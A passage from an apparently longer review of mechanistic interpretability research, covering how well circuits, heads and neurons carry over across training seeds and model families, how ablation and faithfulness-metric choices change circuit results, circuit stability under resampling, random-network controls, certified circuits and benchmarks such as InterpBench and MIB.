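A newer study repeated the name task on ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seed. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), all ten runs are 91–99% accurate, but they divide the work differently. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer on at least 90% of prompts:

- one head was enough in two runs
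- two heads were needed in four runs
- three heads were needed in three runs
- the smallest set they found in the remaining run had five heads

In one run, a single head could carry the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another no single head could do so on more than 23.6%. The size of the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer also changed during training, in 106 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

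A team that happened to study the run with the 99.4% head could reasonably report that one head performs the task. Another team using the same architecture and training data could find no such head, and both would be right about their own model. "GPT-2 small has three name movers" is therefore a fact about one training run, and studying that run for longer could not show how typical the number is.

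### Few neurons match one for one

Individual neurons carry over even less well than heads. Gurnee and colleagues compared five training runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, keeping the two model sizes separate. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and looked for its closest counterpart in each of the other four runs.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will look similar by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

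excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 before mixing and 0.25 after, its excess is the difference, 0.55. A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one GPT-2 medium model met that threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

The neurons that passed usually had clear roles. Some respond to words that begin with a certain letter, one to the token after a comma, and another to medical text. Their closest counterparts also tended to be at similar depths.

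The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. The test is also strict, because it requires one neuron to match one neuron. If one model detects cars with a single neuron and another uses two, all three neurons may fail the test even though both models represent cars, so the low figures don't show that models learn different concepts. The figures suggest that a team that labels every neuron in one model would have to relabel nearly all of them after retraining with a new seed, even with the same data.

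### Kinds of head that recur across families

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence that a part's function can recur in quite different models. Successor heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". To test a head, the researchers use the model's weights to pass "Monday" through the first MLP block and then through the head, and check which day's score the head raises most. A head qualifies if it picks the next item for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters.

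Such heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This is unlikely to be luck, since even a random choice among the seven days would be right only one time in seven.

The models also represent the items in a similar way. One feature is active for "2", "32" and "February", because each one's position in its sequence ends in 2. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers took the representation of "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head then favoured "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They failed for days and letters. On ordinary text, the same head also helped to complete acronyms, so the name "successor head" describes only its most common function.

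#### The same heads with different importance

A model can contain a type of attention head without depending on it much. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by where they attend, ablated each group, and measured the change in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points.

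| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The most damaging group differs from model to model. Xu found similar variation in three other tasks and concluded that the procedure for finding a circuit carries over to other models, but the circuit itself does not.

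The results don't fully support that conclusion, because ablation can hide a head's role. Pythia 1B may have backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. Ablating its name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53. Some effects also don't show up in accuracy. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed its accuracy but cut its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

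GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher in only 57% of Xu's tests, compared with 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' tests. The gap is unexplained, but the prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way. Xu's study is reasonable evidence that the importance of each kind of head varies between model families, but weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms.

### One circuit, two tasks

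A mechanism can also recur in a different task within the same model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first reproduced the name circuit in GPT-2 medium. They then gave the model a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. The model always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

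Largely the same heads detect repetition and copy the answer in both tasks. The main difference comes between those steps, where the colour task relies on "content gatherer" heads instead of S-inhibition heads. The content gatherers signal to the copying heads which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that were important in either task, 25 (78%) were important in both.

The S-inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced three of these heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Choosing the wrong colours requires knowing the right answer, so this isn't a practical repair. More informatively, the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the explanation of the name task predicts.

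The 78% overlap is probably near the top of the range, because the researchers chose the colour task for its resemblance to the name task. Only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit were also in the name circuit. Even the two similar tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. They had five of their ten most important heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of these heads still did the same kind of copying.

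### A 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the usual circuit analysis methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on this task, barely above chance, while the full model scored 68%. When only the larger model can do a task, researchers have to study the larger model to find out how it does it.

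The methods still worked at this size. Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, and 45 of them accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right answer's label and copy it. They identify the right answer using information that earlier heads collect from its text. Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from these earlier heads because the ones they found in GPT-2 medium do a similar job.

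Lieberum and colleagues then guessed that the correct letter heads use an item's place in a list, such as "third". They compressed the signals that determine where these heads attend into three dimensions, and the heads worked as well as before on ordinary questions.

Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction to the question made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used numbers, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Part of the signal therefore represents an item's place in the list, and part is specific to the letters A to D.

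The explanation failed in the model it was built for after a small change to the prompt. Changing the labels is much easier than studying a second large model, so a team should try unfamiliar inputs before looking for the same mechanism in another model.

### Why a model has the mechanism at all

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the science of AI, objects to studying only the finished model. The final checkpoint can show what a model computes, but not why training produced that computation or whether another run would produce it too. Its example is neurons that respond to only one class of image. These seemed a promising way to understand image classifiers until researchers found that such neurons could harm performance. Later work explained them as leftovers from early training.

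Induction heads are the main success of studies that follow a mechanism through training. Researchers saw these heads form abruptly, just as models became better at learning from examples in the prompt. Later studies complicated this link by showing that models can come to rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. Researchers could not have seen the link or the later change by studying only one checkpoint.

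They also argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is a scientific claim at the wrong level if the neuron's role changes from run to run. As further evidence they cite *Start Making Sense(s)*, in which Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart appear in different layers depending on the seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives a medical example of the risk. If researchers find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease, they shouldn't treat the circuit as an account of the disease until it recurs with other seeds.

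The objection matters less to a company that has to monitor one particular model, because it needs to know what that model does, whatever the cause. Biderman and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful for checking products. Most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints or models trained with other random seeds, so outside researchers often can't do the studies of training that the paper calls for.

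### How detailed a first study should be

Descriptions of what a part does and the order of a model's steps carry over best to other models and training runs, while head indices, the number of heads that share a job, and individual neurons carry over worst. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the input, with circuits that had different parts but shared a core computation. Even a description of the steps can fail to carry over. In one case, small changes to a network's design led it to learn a different method of modular addition.

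A first study should therefore go deep enough to establish, by testing, what the main parts do and how they work together. It should then check the findings on unusual inputs, another seed if one exists, and a second family of models. Tracing the last few per cent of the connections or labelling every neuron is worthwhile only after that, unless the team needs to edit or monitor that exact model. In that case the details matter from the start, and the team will have to check them again whenever the developer trains the model further.

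Part of this checking now takes only minutes. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran EAP-IG on six families of models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and each search took between 86 and 366 seconds. Trott argues that such tools don't make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers who analysed every new model would still need a way to say how the results agree or differ.

The searches also return lists of components, the part of an explanation least likely to match across models. To compare what the components do, researchers need a quick test that works on any model, such as the one for successor heads. They have to study at least one model closely to devise that test, but can then apply it to other models without repeating the close study.

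## Controlled tests of circuit-discovery methods

The components that a search returns depend not only on the model but also on the prompts, the ablation, the score and the search algorithm. To separate these influences, researchers keep the model fixed and change one part of the procedure at a time, so any change in the circuit or its score comes from the procedure.

### One circuit, many scores

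Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders did this for faithfulness scores in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Testing a circuit by ablation involves at least six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to treat each word position separately
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
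- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the name circuit from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave the score of 87%. Ablating connections, which fits the description better, pushed the median score well over 100%. The score fell when they used values from a single altered prompt instead of averages, and when they ignored word positions. Averaging over more prompts raised it.

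Some of the variation comes from the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.75, or 91%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives (80% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When percentages are calculated first, prompts on which the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the average, and Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

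They argue that some choices about how to test a circuit follow from the claim being made, so if a circuit is described as a set of connections, the test should be on connections. Other choices change what task the circuit has to do. If ablated parts are set to zero, for example, the name circuit would also need the parts that work out that the next word should be a name.

A small transformer whose weights encode a known program shows how the choice of replacement values can change which connections look necessary. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its values with those from another input changes nothing and makes the connection look unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros removes the positions and makes it look essential. An earlier comparison used zeros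 to define the correct circuit but values from other inputs to run its three search algorithms, and the algorithms seemed to fail. When both steps used the same kind of replacement, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Strict tests of six circuits

Interpreting a score also requires a standard for what counts as good enough. Shi and colleagues developed three strict tests based on the idea of a circuit.

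1. **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
2. **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
3. **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To measure the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed pieces of them.

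| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs written into a transformer's weights | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The researchers could remove about half of the connections in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in its name circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. Wang and colleagues' own minimality check could not reveal these unnecessary connections because it tested whole heads.

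A circuit that fails all three tests can still be better than a random one. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, presumably because a random circuit does not work if it lacks even a few essential connections. A circuit passes the first two tests when the data reveal no clear difference, so a pass may only mean that there was too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

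They also found a problem with measuring necessity. Corrupting the name circuit or the greater-than circuit did more damage than corrupting the complete model when they used values from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. A large drop after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that its boundary is in the right place.

### New samples of the same prompts

These tests take a circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether the search would find the same circuit again. They ran EAP-IG and related methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and compared circuits by their overlap:

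overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

The researchers found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits when they resampled the prompts, drawing a new set from the old one so that some prompts were repeated and others left out. Two circuits of 100 connections each have about this overlap if they share 72 of their 128 distinct connections. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases.

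Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. This may be partly because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct original prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their own circuits averaged well below that.

The instability begins with single connections. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the effect of each connection exactly and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. The search then keeps only connections that score above a cut-off, so a connection with a score near the cut-off may be in the circuit for one sample but not the next.

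Changing the search settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two greater-than circuits had an overlap of only 0.086. One had 10 connections and the other 28, with 3 in common, yet each failed to match the model's answers on about a fifth of the prompts. For the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of 9 and 6 connections that shared one. Both of these circuits were poor, failing to match the model's answers on at least about 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is little evidence of how much good circuits differ.

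Repeating a circuit search 100 times takes mostly computer time, so a team should do it before spending weeks working out the role of a connection that might not appear in the next run.

### Different circuits, same computation

The overlap measure counts every connection equally, so low overlap could mean either that the model has several mechanisms or that the search finds the same mechanism each time with different peripheral connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their 75 circuits to distinguish these cases. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five again. The model must then produce the target. The task is the same whether the words are rare or common, so any difference between the circuits comes from word frequency or from the search.

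The circuits initially appeared to be specialised by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest of the five models, overlap averaged 0.385 between circuits for words of the same frequency and 0.366 between circuits for words of different frequencies. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. The share of connections used for every word group fell from 66% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest. From these results alone, a team could have concluded that larger models use increasingly separate circuits to copy rare and common words.

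Three further tests pointed the other way.

- **Adding connections.** The researchers started with the core common to all word groups and added connections specific to one group. In Pythia-1.4B this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that group's words and by 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random connections added 1 point.
- **A larger core.** In the four larger models, connections found for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that separated the common core from a full circuit.
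- **Swapping activations.** The researchers overwrote the activation at the final position with one from a prompt in another word group. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a group worked almost exactly as well.

Repeated searches on the same kind of words also found different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs. But across the five models, a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. Each search seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

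Tests that find no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling memorised pairs. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model, and the same tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the smallest advantage the tests could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers did not test for specialisation at particular word positions or among features inside a component.

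The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Results from a second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation. The circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger in that task, and in four of the five models the circuits found with common nouns transferred better.

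#### How a looser test inflates accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that the search had selected. Many studies use a more lenient test that keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component. If a head has 200 outgoing connections and the search selected three, the lenient test keeps all 200.

The generous test raised the accuracy of the core common to all word groups by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. These figures don't apply to complete circuits, which were already fairly accurate under the strict test. In Pythia-1.4B, the common core can barely do the task, but the generous test makes it look like a nearly complete explanation.

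A stricter test can give a higher score. Testing connections raised the name circuit's score, possibly because it cuts connections from the negative heads. The safest course is to test exactly the parts that the paper claims make up the circuit.

The choice of algorithm also affected the circuits' quality. The researchers extracted the circuits with ACDC, which took about 736 GPU-hours in total. EAP-IG is much faster, but in the four larger models its circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many connections to reach even half the model's accuracy. It does best on average in the *MIB* benchmark, so this weakness may be specific to the copying task, but a team should check for it before replacing ACDC with a faster method.

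### Circuits for six tasks

Just as low overlap between circuits can hide a shared mechanism, high overlap can suggest one that isn't there. Li and Subramani tested this by comparing circuits for quite different tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, copying a colour from the prompt, and two sets of science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit then consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of these small circuits. They used three measures:

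reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right, 80% after losing a random set of components and 20% after losing the addition circuit. Necessity is (80 − 20) ÷ 90, or 0.67. If removing the other five tasks' circuits leaves addition at 22% on average, accuracy falls 70 points without the addition circuit and 68 without the others, so the specificity gap is only 2 points. The addition circuit clearly matters for addition, but only about as much as the other tasks' circuits do.

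The real results were close to this. The researchers ran everything with EAP-IG and with RelP, another fast scoring method.

| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but share few neurons across examples. These conclusions held when the ablations used averages instead of zeros.

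#### Why the larger parts are not specific

The MLP blocks explain much of this result. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit can include about 23 components. If all 23 are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks are. That overlap would produce both the high reuse and the low specificity.

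In Llama-3.2-3B, where heads make up more of each circuit, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of the three heads attended nearly eight times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt, which suggests a general function. Li and Subramani point out that a model may well reuse the same components for many purposes, so the overlap need not be a flaw in the method. But ablating those components to remove one ability would damage the others.

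There were exceptions in both directions. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks, so even this coarse level of analysis can reveal a circuit specific to one task. By contrast, removing the neuron circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on that task. Boolean logic had high reuse but low necessity, so a component can appear in most examples' circuits without mattering much.

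In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

#### The method affects the list more than the task does

EAP-IG and RelP produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. It would therefore be easier to guess from a list of components which algorithm produced it than which task it was for. Much of the 0.56 overlap comes from the MLP blocks that EAP-IG tends to select, but that tendency is itself a property of the algorithm.

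The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between the name and colour tasks would now be weak evidence of a shared algorithm on its own, because unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily. Their experiment that redirected certain heads' attention is stronger evidence.

### Untrained networks as a control

Medical trials compare a drug with a placebo. The nearest equivalent for an interpretability method is a network that has learned nothing.

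In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. As the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

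Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because the activations of a network with random weights still contain information about the words in a review. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference. A method's result can therefore be far better than chance but no better than its result on an untrained network.

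*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because they find features that look interpretable even in transformers with random weights. This matters most for surveys, where a result of 90% interpretable features means much less if the same procedure gives 80% for an untrained copy of the model.

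The comparison doesn't need many untrained copies. The probability that the trained network outscores all of 20 random ones by luck is 1 ÷ (20 + 1), or just under 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends more specific controls that need less computation, such as resetting one block or shuffling the labels. These may suit circuits better, because an untrained model can't complete "The opposite of hot is" and so has little behaviour for a circuit to explain, while a model with one block reset may still do part of the task.

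#### Autoencoders with different seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model is another simple control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, were more sensitive to the seed than an older design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

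The features that recur across seeds seem to be the important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

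Even the unstable features contained some signal. Autoencoders with different seeds can find the same small region of activation space and divide it into different features, just as two people can draw different but equally correct pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data where they knew the true features. A team should therefore hesitate to base an explanation on one rare feature from one autoencoder, but a group of related features may be real even if its members change from seed to seed.

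### Certified circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that survive many searches. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee, using a procedure that works with any search algorithm.

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a probability of, say, 60%.
2. Run the search on what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part enters the circuit.
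4. Keep a part if it clearly enters more than 95% of the time, reject it if it is clearly left out more than 95% of the time, and otherwise make no decision. Undecided parts stay out of the circuit.

The guarantee says that each decision would be the same for any dataset within a certain number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If t is the threshold in step 4 and p is the chance of deletion,

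number of edits = log(1.5 − t) ÷ log(p), rounded down

With t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would extend the guarantee to five edits, but would leave too few examples for the search if the dataset is small. Because the researchers reuse computations across the 1,000 runs, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

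On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for the name and greater-than tasks had 58% and 75% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits. Both kinds answered every ordinary test prompt correctly, so the extra connections were evidently not needed for right answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar but smaller benefit when they kept the connections found in most of their runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

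The image results look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. But the test gives each circuit only pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit can score well by predicting "crocodile" too readily. The certified circuits also can't be faithful accounts of the full model, because they are right far more often than it is. The name circuit had a milder form of the same fault, since it failed to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors.

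The guarantee covers only small changes to the dataset, not a different ablation, score or search algorithm, or another training run of the model. A search that always favours MLP blocks will favour them in all 1,000 runs, and the certified circuit will reflect that bias. Anani and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour.

### How much to believe a circuit claim

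*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Claims about circuits are mostly causal or mechanistic, but they differ greatly in how much they assert. The claims below are ordered from least to most demanding, with roughly the confidence each deserves.

1. **"These parts matter."** High confidence, if removing them does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and kind. Most of the circuits that Li and Subramani tested passed. The opposite claim, that a part doesn't matter, deserves less, because a backup may have taken over.
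2. **"These parts are enough."** Moderate confidence, and only for the stated prompts, score and ablation. The test must keep exactly the parts that the claim names.
3. **"These parts are for this task."** Low confidence for heads and MLP blocks unless the researchers have also removed the circuits of unrelated tasks and found less damage. Neurons have a better record, but the name task is a warning against assuming it.
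4. **"This is the circuit."** Low confidence after one search. Agreement across resampled prompts, settings and a second algorithm can raise it, but the copying experiments suggest that many models have no single correct set of connections. "This is one circuit that can do the task" is easier to defend.
5. **"This part does this job."** No confidence from a search alone, since it assigns no jobs. Moderate to high confidence if researchers changed what the part reads or writes and later parts responded as predicted, as they did when Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal in the name circuit.
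6. **"This is the algorithm."** Low confidence by default, even for a faithful and stable circuit, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. It rises when an explanation passes a test that its rivals would fail, or predicts something nobody would otherwise have tried, such as disrupting Claude's line breaks with "@@". Repeating an automated search can't supply that kind of evidence, so a team that wants to make this claim has to study the mechanism closely.

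## Tests against known answers

In an ordinary language model, researchers can't check whether an explanation with a high faithfulness score is correct, because nobody knows the correct one. They can check in models whose algorithm they know in advance, and in networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation.

### Models with a built-in algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights. The paper compares doing interpretability without such models to designing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

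Compiled models are simple enough that another network can often recover their programs from their weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained such a network in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers behaved the same way as the original program. Many of the recovered programs were therefore equivalent to the original but not identical to it.

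Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, which doesn't happen in ordinary training, so a method could do well on compiled models and fail on real ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits, nearly all of which came from compiled programs.

1. **Assign roles.** Match each step of the program to an attention head or MLP block in the new transformer, and leave some heads without a role.
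2. **Swap matching parts.** Replace the value of one step with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same answer as the program.
3. **Silence the rest.** Replace the activations of parts that have no role, and penalise any change in the answer.

Without the third part, heads outside the intended circuit still affected the output, even in transformers that gave the right answers.

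Researchers can then score a discovery method by the probability that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On 16 of the models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of the model to keep. An earlier comparison of the two, based largely on circuits people had found by hand, was inconclusive. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. EAP, the simpler method it builds on, did poorly, possibly because this kind of training leaves very small gradients.

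Each of these models is tiny and runs only one algorithm, so a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on large language models. Failure is more informative, since a method that can't find the circuit in these models is unlikely to find one in a harder case.

#### Testing faithfulness itself

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench models to test the faithfulness score instead of the search for circuits. They replaced some connections in each known circuit to create rivals of the same size. They checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts.

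When the ablation values came from other prompts, the better circuit usually scored higher on faithfulness. In comparisons between a known circuit and a rival, the worse one scored higher at most 9.3% of the time for any model. When the ablation values were zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons in one model, and these wrongly favoured circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the better ones. The researchers also used values from other prompts when measuring how often answers matched, which favours that kind of ablation. But the circuit that wrongly scored lower was usually the one they knew to be in the model.

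When pairs of circuits that four discovery methods found in ordinary language models were compared, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 13.2–24.4% of comparisons, depending on the method. A better search algorithm can't correct this, because even if it finds the better circuit, that circuit may score lower than a worse one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the field's main shared test, which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables inside a model. The circuit track covers the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It summarises each method's curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways:

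CPR = area under the curve

CMD = area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 3 at every size would have a CPR of 3 and a CMD of 2, which is a better CPR but a worse CMD.

The benchmark also includes one transformer trained to do the name task with a known circuit. The table compares results on that model with CMD on the same task in two ordinary models.

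| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The version of EAP-IG that varies inputs had the best average CPR and CMD, but it was mediocre at finding the known circuit. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain this result. One known circuit is also too few to rank methods reliably. Still, the results show that a method can match a model's behaviour well without being good at finding the right connections.

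#### Finding variables

In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables in the model's activations. For example, an algorithm that adds 17 + 25 by carrying a 1 outputs 42. If researchers replace that carry with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32. If the model uses the same algorithm, it should also output 32 when they make the matching replacement in its activations.

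Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions in activation space, did best among the original methods. In Gemma-2 2B, it produced the expected answer 77% of the time, averaged over layers, for a variable that stores the position of the right choice in a multiple-choice question. Selected neurons (here, any single dimensions of the activations) reached 63%, and selected sparse autoencoder features reached 51%. No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable, and the models may not have one.

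#### Later results

In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, three teams entered eight circuit methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging several methods' scores gave the strongest CPR results. Dropping connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative gave especially good CMD results. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. On the variable track, more flexible methods beat distributed alignment search, but they warn that a sufficiently flexible method may find variables the model doesn't have.

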